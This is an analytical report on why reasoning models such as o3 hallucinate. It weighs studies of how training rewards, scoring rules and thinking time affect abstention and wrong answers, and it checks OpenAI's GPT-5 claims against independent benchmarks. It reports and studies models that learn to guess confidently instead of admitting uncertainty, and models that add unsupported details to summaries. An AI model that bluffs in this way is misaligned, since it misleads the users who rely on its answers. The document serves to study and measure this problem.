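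The researchers propose removing this conflict by stating the scoring rule in the question, as some school exams do. They offered the models half credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer. When they scored the answers with that penalty, the check raised every model's average by 0.03 to 0.12 points per question. The check also helped slightly when they told the models never to abstain, but in that test the model picked the better answer when its answers disagreed, instead of abstaining.

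GPT-5-mini's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 63.2% to 1.5% when the prompt told it to make its best guess. A low abstention rate can therefore reflect a model's interpretation of its task as well as its knowledge. If training led o3 to answer every question as if it were on an exam, o3 could have come to abstain less often without losing any knowledge.

The experiment supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage developers from adopting safeguards. It does not test whether using such scores as rewards teaches a model to guess, because the researchers did not train any models. They also did not include non-reasoning models for comparison.

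The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts much of the incentive argument, which it notes is not new, but doubts that better scoring can fix errors on unfamiliar questions. It gives the example of an altered riddle. In the original, a boy's father dies in a car accident, and the surgeon who cannot operate on the boy turns out to be his mother. In the altered version the mother dies, so the surgeon is the father, yet models have answered that the surgeon is the boy's other mother. A penalty for wrong answers will not prevent such errors when the model is confident in its answer.

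The *Nature* results give this objection some support. Kalai and colleagues also offered the models 75% or 90% credit for abstaining, which corresponds to penalties of 3 and 9 points for a wrong answer. Without the consistency check, all four models averaged below zero when scored with those penalties, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They either misjudged how likely they were to be right or failed to act on their doubts. Training with penalties might improve both, but stating the credit for abstaining in the question was not enough.

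A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge called the paper "a giant cope" that blames the evaluations instead of the technology. The complaint is partly fair, because although OpenAI does not control other organisations' benchmarks, it does choose the rewards it uses in training and which of its models to release. It could penalize wrong answers even if no public leaderboard did. The paper's account of benchmarks explains why a company might be reluctant to do this, since its models might then rank lower.

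### Lost abstentions and added details

The guessing argument is consistent with o3 abstaining less often than o1 on PersonQA and giving more right and more wrong answers. If o3 lacks any facts that o1 knew, the argument would not explain that loss.

The guessing argument does not explain R1's additions to summaries. A model summarizing an article about *Weekly Idol* has no missing answer to guess, and adding that the show is South Korean does not improve its chance of completing the task. Most of the additions that Vectara's annotators found were benign, so a penalty for false statements would have left many of them in place. To discourage them, DeepSeek would have to penalize statements that the source does not support, including true ones.

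## Experiments on training method and length of reasoning

If rewarding only correct answers teaches a model to guess, two copies of a model that differ only in their reward should abstain at different rates. OpenAI has published no such comparison for its o-series, but other researchers have run several on open models, which anyone can download and train further. These models have at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and o3 is probably much larger, but the researchers know what changed between copies.

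Other studies compare models that companies had already released, including better-known systems such as DeepSeek-R1. However, a released reasoning model usually differs from its counterpart in data, reward and training method all at once.

### Refusals before and after training on mathematics

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured how often four small models refused unanswerable questions before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Three were Qwen models from Alibaba and one was a Llama model from Meta. The training set held 40,007 problems, mostly from competitions. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned nothing. Because all the problems had solutions, the models were never rewarded for refusing.

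The researchers tested the models on three sets of unanswerable questions: word problems that people had labelled as unsolvable, competition problems altered so that they no longer had an answer, and factual questions such as where all aliens are located. The instructions listed "I don't know" as an allowed reply, and any other answer counted as a hallucination. After training, every model refused less often on all three sets. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The refusal rate after training was 2% or less in nine of the twelve combinations of model and question set.

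This experiment is the most direct evidence for the guessing argument's assumption that a habit learned on mathematics carries over to questions of fact. The models trained only on solvable mathematics problems, but afterward they also refused fewer factual questions. However, those questions included ones that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located, whereas SimpleQA and PersonQA ask for known facts that the model may not have learned. The models also refused little before the training, with average rates between 0% and 20% on the experiment's tests. The experiment therefore shows that such training can remove a weak tendency to refuse, but not that it can remove a strong one like o1's on PersonQA.

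Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. The table gives the percentage of unanswerable questions each model refused after training.

| Model | Word problems, standard training | Word problems, 10% unanswerable | Factual questions, standard training | Factual questions, 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
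| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 81 | 1 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 | 85 | 9 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 | 4 | 16 | 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 | 79 | 1 | 70 |

Accuracy on solvable mathematics mostly fell by 5 points or less, though three of the models lost 7 to 10 points on a contest set of only 40 questions. The smallest model learned to refuse reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. At 50%, the loss of accuracy was clearer, and the average for Qwen2.5-7B dropped from about 55% to 45%.

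Shi and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. Their tests can't establish that, because all five sets of answerable questions were mathematical. A model that replied "I don't know" to every factual question would score 100% on the aliens test. Testing the conclusion would require checking whether the trained models still answer answerable factual questions.

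### Changing only the reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), a team from Meta and two American universities, trained models on factual questions in *TruthRL*, so the habit did not have to carry over from mathematics. They compared two rewards under the algorithm that DeepSeek used for R1, which scores each reply relative to the others in its group. Both rewards gave +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. The first also gave −1 for an abstention, while the second gave 0.

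The first reward does not train the model to prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The second makes abstaining more likely whenever wrong answers in a group outnumber correct ones. For example, a group with one wrong answer and one abstention has an average reward of −0.5, so training favours the abstention. With two correct answers, one wrong answer and one abstention, the average is +0.25, so training discourages the abstention.

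The table shows averages, in percent, over four factual tests in which the models had no documents to consult. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 73 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 28.6 | 70.6 | 0.8 | 71 |
| Abstentions scored above wrong answers | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 41 |
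| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62 |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 | 63 |
| Abstentions scored above wrong answers | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40 |

Rewarding only correct answers produced the pattern seen from o1 to o3 on PersonQA. Both trained models gave more right answers, but their wrong answers increased by more, and they almost never abstained. The share of attempted answers that were wrong barely changed, so there is no sign that the training made the models lose knowledge. Kalai and colleagues trained no models in their 2026 experiment on scoring rules, and this result adds the missing evidence from training for small models trained on facts.

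The reward that distinguished abstentions from wrong answers removed far more wrong answers than correct ones. Compared with copies rewarded only for correct answers, the Qwen model gave 58 fewer wrong answers and 10 fewer right ones per 100 questions, and the Llama model gave 43 fewer wrong and 6 fewer right. Under the scoring rule used earlier, those copies score higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.17 points for Qwen and 0.13 for Llama. But the Qwen model trained to abstain withheld 91% of its answers on MuSiQue, a test that requires combining several facts.

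When the researchers supplied search results with each question, however, rewarding only correct answers raised the Llama model's accuracy from 37.7% to 52.2% and lowered its share of wrong answers from 54.1% to 47.7%. The model still almost never abstained after training, but it could find many of the answers in the search results that it would otherwise have had to guess.

Papers from 2026 report the same effect of rewarding only correct answers, but are more cautious about rewarding abstention as a remedy. *KARL* (2026) reports that rewarding only correct answers improves accuracy but suppresses abstention entirely. It also reports that a fixed three-level reward can fail because, early in training, many groups of sampled replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so training keeps reinforcing abstention. Once a model abstains every time, all its replies earn the same reward and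 it stops learning. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) treats the reward for abstaining as tunable, and reports that moderate values reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

### Comparisons of released models

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the answer depends on how a developer trains the models. The paper compares 12 reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an older and easier test. It groups the reasoning models by training method: imitation of worked examples followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, and imitation alone, usually of a stronger model's reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent for two pairs from each group.

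| Training | Comparison | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 to 28.5 | 76.8 to 79.0 |
| Both | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off to on | 5.8 to 6.7 | 61.1 to 65.1 |
| Reinforcement only | MiMo-7B-Base to MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 to 1.8 | 45.4 to 15.5 |
| Reinforcement only | Qwen2.5-32B to DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 to 5.9 | 64.1 to 58.5 |
| Imitation only | Llama-3.1-8B to its R1-trained version | 7.2 to 3.9 | 63.2 to 47.2 |
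| Imitation only | Llama-3.3-70B to its R1-trained version | 21.9 to 16.9 | 74.1 to 75.2 |

All four models trained with both methods were more accurate than their counterparts on both tests. The other eight mostly did worse. Yao and colleagues concluded that combining the methods tends to reduce hallucination, while using only one tends to increase it.

Yao and colleagues measured only accuracy, which also falls when a model abstains more or never finishes an answer, so their figures support a narrower conclusion. They found that some models got stuck repeating the same line of thought, and in one of their examples the model never produced an answer. This repetition appeared in 17.8% of the failed SimpleQA outputs they examined from DeepMath-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement alone, and in 5.6% of those from GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had both kinds of training. Some of the SimpleQA gains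 are also only about 1 point, which could be due to chance at such low accuracies.

DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning alone, answered more SimpleQA questions correctly than its base model. Skipping supervised fine-tuning therefore does not always reduce factual accuracy. The drops in accuracy in MiMo and the other models could have come from their size, training data or training time.

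The pairs are uneven. Qwen3-32B is one model with its reasoning switched on or off, so that comparison does not vary the training. DeepSeek did not make R1 from the V3 chat model. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, calls these comparisons "pipeline-confounded" because data, rewards and optimization change together. Yao and colleagues acknowledged that they had not trained the models themselves and that stricter controls were needed. In early 2026 another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), still said it was debated whether fully trained reasoning models hallucinate more.

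Yao and colleagues also measured calibration, which bears more directly on guessing. They asked each question ten times and compared how often a model gave its most common answer with how often that answer was right. A perfectly calibrated model would have a gap of zero. The average gap was smaller for GLM-4-Z1-32B than for its base model (0.12 against 0.146) and larger for the three single-method models reported, most of all Qwen3-14B (0.183 against 0.110). A model whose consistency is a poor guide to its accuracy has less information for deciding whether to abstain. The researchers also reported that these models' internal states had lost information about uncertainty, but their figures for this are almost identical to the TriviaQA accuracies and so add little.

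The disadvantage of released reasoning models is clearer in longer answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested models on six sets of open-ended requests, such as asking for someone's biography. An automatic checker called VeriScore split each answer into claims and searched the web for support. It found support for 44.7% of DeepSeek-R1's claims, against 55.0% for V3, and for 38.3% of the claims from Alibaba's QwQ-32B, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

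The two reasoning models fell short in different ways. QwQ made more supported claims per answer than its counterpart (27.3 against 21.9), but a larger share of its claims were unsupported, which resembles o3's "more claims" pattern. R1 made fewer supported claims than V3 (27.0 against 30.7), so its lower score did not result from giving more correct detail. R1's results also qualify Vectara's reassuring finding that most of the model's additions to short articles were true or acceptable. When R1 had to supply all the facts itself, more than half of its claims lacked support.

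### Thinking on, thinking off

Many reasoning models let the user turn thinking off or set how long it lasts, so researchers can vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the model and its training the same. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, did this for 14 models without search tools, using 800 SimpleQA questions and two other factual tests. They told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know".

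One experiment compared six models with thinking off or set to minimal, and with a modest amount of thinking. The SimpleQA results are in percent.

| Model | Right, off | Right, on | Wrong, off | Wrong, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1 | 41.4 | 24.5 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 40.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 48.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0 | 25.9 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
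| Qwen3-8B | 3.8 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0 | 3.4 | 48.6 | 33.1 |

With thinking on, GPT-5 attempted about 12 more questions per 100 but got 21 more right, so answering more questions cannot explain the whole gain. Thinking must have helped it recall facts it already held but could not produce immediately. The two Qwen models gained no accuracy and gave fewer wrong answers only because they abstained more. Gemini and Claude attempted more questions and gave more wrong answers.

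A modest amount of thinking therefore reduced wrong answers in four of the six models, which is evidence against the idea that reasoning itself causes hallucination. Vectara's finding that a step-by-step instruction lowered V3's hallucination rate on summaries is further evidence against it. The comparison is less controlled for Claude, because the researchers also told it to use its full thinking allowance when thinking was on.

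### Longer thinking in the same model

Thinking beyond that modest amount improved accuracy much less. o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens (pieces of text) at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed on any of the three tests. Wrong answers often increased. On SimpleQA, going from short to long thinking raised the share of wrong answers by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. These increases are well above the roughly 5 points below which differences could be due to chance with 800 questions.

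Two models, however, gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA. The error rate fell by 4.4 points for Grok-3 mini and by over 12 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning.

Zhao and colleagues compared each model's answers question by question with shorter and longer thinking. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions on which it had abstained when thinking briefly, and the other 5.0% replaced right answers. In the two models that improved, the wrong answers mostly became abstentions (93.1% for Grok-3 mini and 88.8% for the Qwen model) rather than right answers. This points strongly to a change in caution rather than knowledge, although the share of new errors replacing right answers would be low in any model that had few right answers to lose. The same kind of comparison, applied to training instead of thinking time, could show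 whether o3 lost caution or knowledge.

Zhao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why thinking cannot supply missing facts. A model with no outside source can draw only on what training stored in it, however many steps it writes. Let *m* be the number of equally likely answers to a question and *I* the information the model holds about which one is right. Then

probability of not giving the right answer ≥ 1 − (*I* + log 2) / log *m*.

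For a birthday the model has no information about, *I* is 0 and *m* is 365, so the model must fail at least 88% of the time. The bound is loose, since a random guess would fail 99.7% of the time, but it holds for any length of reasoning. Abstentions count as failures here, so the result cannot be used to predict whether the model will guess or abstain.

It also does not explain why longer thinking made several models more likely to guess. Zhao and colleagues suggest confirmation bias, in which a model treats its own tentative answer as evidence. In one example, gpt-oss-20b first wrote that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005". It then invented supporting details, including a reference to checking his CV, and became fairly confident in the wrong year.

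Their statistical evidence for this is weaker than the example. On SimpleQA, the wrong final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's short chains of thought and 17.2% of the way through its long ones. The researchers took this to mean that it appeared earlier in the long chains. But those chains were over eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in them, after roughly three times as much text.

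Extra computing power does not always encourage guessing. When Zhao and colleagues had models answer each question 15 times and take a majority vote, wrong answers fell for every model they tried, including by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and about 5 for o3-mini. This was mostly because the models abstained more often, as in the consistency check by Kalai and colleagues. Longer thinking also helped when GPT-5 mini had a search tool. On 200 questions about hard-to-find information, its accuracy rose from 41.2% to 53.0% as it thought longer, and its wrong answers fell from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, its accuracy stayed the same with longer thinking and its wrong answers rose by more than 10 points.

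Tests from 2026 show that the result about longer thinking does not always generalise. *HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on an artificial world whose true state the testers know, so remembered facts matter little. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose only from 7.2% to 8.1% overall, though it rose from 19.7% to 27.1% on questions about cause and effect.

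*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on terms and entities that do not exist. The reasoning models hallucinated more than the non-reasoning ones. They were more likely to abstain when asked directly whether something existed, but failed more often on questions that assumed it did, such as when it happened. However, gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at medium effort than at low effort, the reverse of the general trend in Zhao's SimpleQA results. That comparison is harder to interpret because the model often ran past the length limit before finishing at medium and high effort.

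### Rewarding true claims in long answers

Abstention is a poor remedy for a biography or an essay, in which some claims are right and others wrong. Chen and colleagues designed a reward for such answers and used it to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before writing. If an answer makes *T* claims and VeriScore finds support for *F* of them, it earns

*F*/(*T* + 1) + λ log(1 + *F*) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers it, otherwise 0).

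The first term rewards precision, the share of claims that are supported. The 1 added to the denominator keeps very short answers from scoring too well. An answer with a single supported claim earns 0.50, one with nine supported claims out of ten earns 0.82, and one with 40 out of 50 earns 0.78. The second term rewards detail. The third compares the answer with the untrained model's reply, to keep the model from filling its answers with true but irrelevant facts. If μ is 0.1 and only the 50-claim answer wins its comparison, its score rises to 0.88, above the ten-claim answer's 0.82.

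The researchers tried several combinations. The numbers of claims are averages per answer, and the last column shows how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, preferred the answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision (%) | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0 |
| Precision only | 69.7 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5 |
| Precision and detail | 74.5 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9 |
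| Precision and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4 |
| All three, detail weighted heavily | 67.0 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7 |

Chen and colleagues chose the version trained for precision and relevance as their main one. It made about half as many unsupported claims as the original model and more supported ones, so it did not gain precision simply by saying less. The version with the highest precision was the least useful. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed correct facts about immigration law.

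This experiment shows that a developer can train a model to write long chains of thought and still reduce its unsupported claims. It doesn't show that the reasoning produced the improvement, because the researchers did not use the same reward to train a copy of the model to answer directly. They also used versions of VeriScore for both training and final scoring, and no people checked the results, so the model may have partly learned what VeriScore accepts.

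According to *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026), a method by Li and Ng bases the reward on the factual accuracy of each step in the chain of thought as well as on the final answer.

### From small open models to o3

The controlled experiments make the guessing explanation for o3 more credible, but they used models of only 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and short training runs, about 200 steps in the case of Shi and colleagues. OpenAI has not disclosed o3's size or the reward used to train it, and a larger model that knows more facts may respond differently. Larger models were found to tolerate a reward for abstaining better, which suggests that such a model might lose fewer right answers if trained to be cautious.

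In these experiments, rewarding only correct answers drove abstention close to zero in small models, which makes it harder to explain why o1 still abstained. The results make it more plausible that OpenAI trained o1 separately to decline uncertain questions. Three of the four models that Shi and colleagues trained refused frequently when a small share of their training tasks rewarded "I don't know".

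The results on thinking time are more relevant to o3, since they include OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. Longer thinking alone raised o3-mini's wrong answers on SimpleQA by more than the 7-point gap between o1 and o3. If o3 thought for longer than o1 in OpenAI's tests, that could explain some of its extra wrong answers. But Zhao and colleagues had told o3-mini to answer only when sure, so it had many abstentions that longer thinking could turn into wrong answers. In OpenAI's results, it withheld under 5% of its SimpleQA answers, so longer thinking could have added few wrong ones.

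None of these studies measured whether models add information that isn't in the article they are summarizing, which is what Vectara counted against R1. The reward for long answers could make this problem worse, because VeriScore checks claims against the web rather than the supplied article. A model that added "South Korean" to its summary of *Weekly Idol* would earn credit for a supported claim.

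## What OpenAI claimed for GPT-5

In August 2025, less than four months after releasing o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI replaced both in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it said hallucinated far less. GPT-5 is a family of models. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model and harder ones to a reasoning model called GPT-5 thinking. Developers can also use two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. OpenAI made its boldest claims about GPT-5 thinking, and those claims were about longer answers, not the short factual questions on which o3 had given more wrong answers than o1.

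### The claims and their conditions

OpenAI reported that, with web search on, responses from GPT-5 thinking were about 80% less likely than o3's to contain a factual error. The company used anonymized prompts representative of what people ask ChatGPT. Without thinking, GPT-5's responses were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain an error.

The Algorithmic Bridge's review *GPT-5 Is Here*, which calls this the model's most important improvement, gives the underlying rates. Errors appeared in 4.8% of responses from GPT-5 thinking, compared with 22% for o3, and in 11.6% of responses from GPT-5 without thinking, compared with 20.6% for GPT-4o. These are reductions of 78% and 44%, which match OpenAI's rounded figures. The review itself gives reductions of 65% and 26%, which do not follow from these rates but may refer to another measure, such as the share of individual claims that were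 wrong.

The two measures can differ a good deal, because a single error makes a whole response count as wrong. Suppose each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A response with 20 claims then has an 18% chance of containing at least one error, compared with about 10% for a response with 10 claims. A model can therefore lower the share of its responses that contain an error by writing shorter answers. OpenAI's announcement did not include the lengths of the responses it compared.

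OpenAI also claimed that GPT-5 thinking produced about six times fewer hallucinations than o3 on LongFact and FActScore, two public sets of open-ended requests for factual information. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025), published the same day, gives rates for these tests with search switched off and the reasoning models set to high effort. The table shows the percentage of claims in the answers that a language model with web access found to be incorrect.

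| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 nano | o3 | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 5.2 | 3.0 | 0.7 |
| LongFact, objects | 1.2 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| FActScore | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.3 | 23.5 | 38.7 | 6.7 |

o3's rate was between 5.2 and 8.4 times GPT-5's. The developer post rounds this to about 80% fewer factual errors, so OpenAI used the same percentage on the same day for two different results. One counts responses with at least one error when the model can search the web, and the other counts individual claims when it cannot.

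GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, made about as few false claims as GPT-5 on LongFact, but GPT-5 did clearly better on FActScore. Much of GPT-5's improvement over o3 therefore came from fixing a fault that o3 and o4-mini had and GPT-4.1 did not. GPT-5 also reasons before answering, so the fault is not an unavoidable result of reasoning.

Greater knowledge cannot explain the improvement either. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in the family, had a much lower error rate than o3 on all three tests. Yet Haas and colleagues found that it answered only 10.2% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, the cleaned version of SimpleQA, against 51.6% for o3. With so much less factual knowledge, it could have a lower error rate only by leaving out more of the claims it was likely to get wrong. It may also have made fewer claims overall. The developer post doesn't give the number of claims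 per answer, which is needed because an answer can score well for precision while containing little useful information, as Chen and colleagues showed in their experiments with rewards for long answers.

### Why the April results still stand

In its April tests, OpenAI asked the models short questions and did not let them search. A model had to recall the fact, decline to answer or get it wrong. In the test on ChatGPT prompts, a model could look the fact up. On LongFact and FActScore, it could choose which facts to mention. For example, an accurate account of a painter's career can leave out the year of a minor prize, but a SimpleQA question may ask only for that year.

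Search makes an especially large difference on this kind of question. According to Haas and colleagues, models score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified when they can use tools. A lower error rate with search may therefore reflect better searching, better reading of the results or more caution, and is weak evidence of what a model can recall.

Search does not explain all of GPT-5's improvement, because the error rate fell by a similar proportion on LongFact and FActScore without search. But the announcement gives no error rate for the ChatGPT prompts with search switched off, so we can't tell how much search contributed to the 80% reduction. Neither launch post compares GPT-5 with o3 on SimpleQA or PersonQA, the two tests the April headlines were based on.

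### The small models on SimpleQA

A month later, OpenAI published its closest like-for-like comparison in a post on why language models hallucinate. It compared o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini, the small reasoning model in the GPT-5 family, on SimpleQA. All figures are percentages, and the last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among attempts |
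|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 |

The newer model gave 2 fewer right answers and 49 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions than o4-mini. Under the earlier scoring rule, o4-mini scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 0.04 of the credit for a right one. For the change from o1 to o3 on PersonQA, the corresponding threshold was 0.7. On these numbers, it is hard to think of a use for which o4-mini would be the better choice.

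Most of this change must come from greater caution. Recall could have improved too, but the totals can be explained without that. If o4-mini had been made to answer every question, it would have got 24% or 25% right, since it declined almost none. gpt-5-thinking-mini would have matched that if it had correctly answered only 2 or 3 of the 52 questions it declined, and it could have got many more of them right.

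gpt-5-thinking-mini gave only 2 fewer correct answers than o4-mini, too small a drop to be explained by declining questions at random. If o4-mini had withheld a random 51 of its 99 answers, it would have lost about 12 correct ones. gpt-5-thinking-mini therefore improved on o4-mini in at least one of two ways. Either it was fairly good at identifying answers that were likely to be wrong, or it was capable of more correct answers than o4-mini and withheld some of them.

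When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was still wrong more often than right. If a right answer adds one point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and "I don't know" scores zero, it averages −0.04 per question and o4-mini averages −0.51. A program that replied "I don't know" to everything would score higher than both.

Haas and colleagues found nearly the same pattern on SimpleQA Verified. GPT-5 mini answered 17.3% of the questions correctly and about 23% wrongly, while o4-mini answered 23.0% correctly and 73.5% wrongly. The drop in correct answers was larger here, at almost 6 percentage points, but if a correct answer earns one point, GPT-5 mini still scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.11 points.

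This caution also depends on the instructions. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, so a developer whose prompt demands an answer could lose most of the benefit.

In August, OpenAI released two open models in the same week as GPT-5 and explained their errors as it had o4-mini's, by saying that smaller models know less. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 78.2% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly and gpt-oss-20b answered 91.4% wrongly. The two models do know less, but they also declined to answer only about 5% and 2% of the questions, respectively.

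### Measuring o4-mini again

o4-mini's SimpleQA scores, as noted earlier, shifted by about 4 points between OpenAI's April and September documents. The August model card, with 23.4% right and 75.0% wrong, nearly matches the September figures, so whatever changed had probably done so by then.

A drift of 4 points is negligible next to the 49-point fall in wrong answers, but it is larger than the 2-point loss of accuracy. Against o4-mini's April score of 20%, gpt-5-thinking-mini would have been 2 points more accurate. OpenAI wrote that the older model performs "slightly better" on accuracy, but the gap is too small to show which model is more accurate.

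The PersonQA results changed much more. In April, o4-mini's accuracy was 36% and its hallucination rate was 48%. In August, OpenAI reported 35.6% and 36.1% for a model it still called o4-mini. The model gave about as many right answers as before and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, because it left 28% of questions unanswered, up from 16%. Among the questions it answered, the share it got wrong fell from 57% to 50%. OpenAI did not explain the difference in the August card.

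That 12-point fall is more than two-thirds of the 17-point rise from o1 to o3 on the same test. The comparison between o1 and o3 is more reliable because both figures come from a single table.

The August card also defines the hallucination rate more clearly than OpenAI's earlier system cards did. For both tests, it defines the rate as whether the model answered the question incorrectly. This makes it more likely that PersonQA's rates, like SimpleQA's, are shares of all questions.

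### Tests by other organisations

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-5 with o3 directly on four tests. Like SimpleQA Verified, it comes from Google, which competes with OpenAI and whose Gemini models take the top places in both. That is a reason for care when comparing Gemini with GPT-5, but it should matter less when comparing GPT-5 with o3.

One of the four tests, FACTS Parametric, resembles SimpleQA. It has 2,104 questions of a kind many users ask, such as who played the harmonica on the theme song of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains all the answers, but five open models had failed every question. FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, which often require combining several facts, and gives every model the same search engine. The table shows percentages, with the shares of wrong answers calculated by subtraction. For FACTS Parametric, those shares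 include the few answers that the grader could not decide on.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified, no search | o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 48 |
| SimpleQA Verified, no search | GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 46 |
| FACTS Parametric, no search | o3 | 57.0 | 41.1 | 1.9 | 42 |
| FACTS Parametric, no search | GPT-5 | 55.7 | 31.0 | 13.3 | 36 |
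| FACTS Search | o3 | 74.8 | 17.9 | 7.3 | 19 |
| FACTS Search | GPT-5 | 77.7 | 13.2 | 9.1 | 15 |

Without search, the two models answered about the same number of questions correctly. GPT-5 scored slightly lower on both tests, though chance could easily explain the gaps. Cheng and colleagues point out that it gave fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. The difference was 10 points on FACTS Parametric, well beyond chance, and 4 points on SimpleQA Verified, which could be chance because that test has only 1,000 questions.

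The large models changed in the same direction as the small ones, but much less. The small pair, which OpenAI chose to illustrate its argument about guessing, shows the effect most strongly. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 answered 44% of SimpleQA's questions wrongly, the same share as o1 in the April system card. The conditions may have differed, but if the figures are comparable, GPT-5 only reversed the rise in errors from o1 to o3 on that test.

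On FACTS Search, GPT-5 gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers than o3 with the same search tool. It searched slightly less (4.3 times per question against 4.6), so it must have used the results better or judged them more carefully. The gap between the small models was larger. GPT-5 mini answered about 10% of the questions wrongly and o4-mini 27%, although they answered nearly the same share correctly. A reduction of a quarter is far smaller than the 80% OpenAI claimed, but it doesn't refute that claim because the tests differed. FACTS Search consists of difficult questions with one short answer each, and the researchers had removed those that a Gemini model could answer without search. OpenAI tested whole responses to ordinary prompts.

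The test of questions about images resembles those responses more closely. Human annotators listed the essential facts for each answer, and an automatic judge checked whether the model covered them and whether it contradicted the list, the image or common knowledge. o3 covered the essential facts slightly more often than GPT-5 (62.2% against 59.9%), though the difference could be due to chance. But 44% of o3's responses contained a contradiction, compared with 35% of GPT-5's. This fits OpenAI's remark in April that o3 tends to make more claims, and it suggests that GPT-5 dropped some of the false ones while omitting few additional essential facts.

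GPT-5's clearest improvement over o3 was that it less often added information missing from a supplied text. OpenAI's two claims did not cover this kind of error. In FACTS Grounding, the model receives a document and is told to answer using only that document. GPT-5 passed in 69.6% of cases and o3 in 36.2%, with margins of error of about 2 points. o3 again did worse than a non-reasoning model, GPT-4.1, which scored 45.6%.

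Vectara's test of short summaries shows no comparable gain, though the coverage of GPT-5's launch included no Vectara result for o3. TechRadar's *Tests reveal that ChatGPT-5 hallucinates less than GPT-4o did* gives hallucination rates of 1.4% for GPT-5, 1.49% for GPT-4o and 0.795% for o3-mini at its high setting. On roughly 1,000 summaries, the headline's difference between GPT-5 and GPT-4o is about one summary, and o3-mini's lead over GPT-5 is about six. The articles are short and the older models already had very low rates by Vectara's classifier, so the test had little room to show an improvement.

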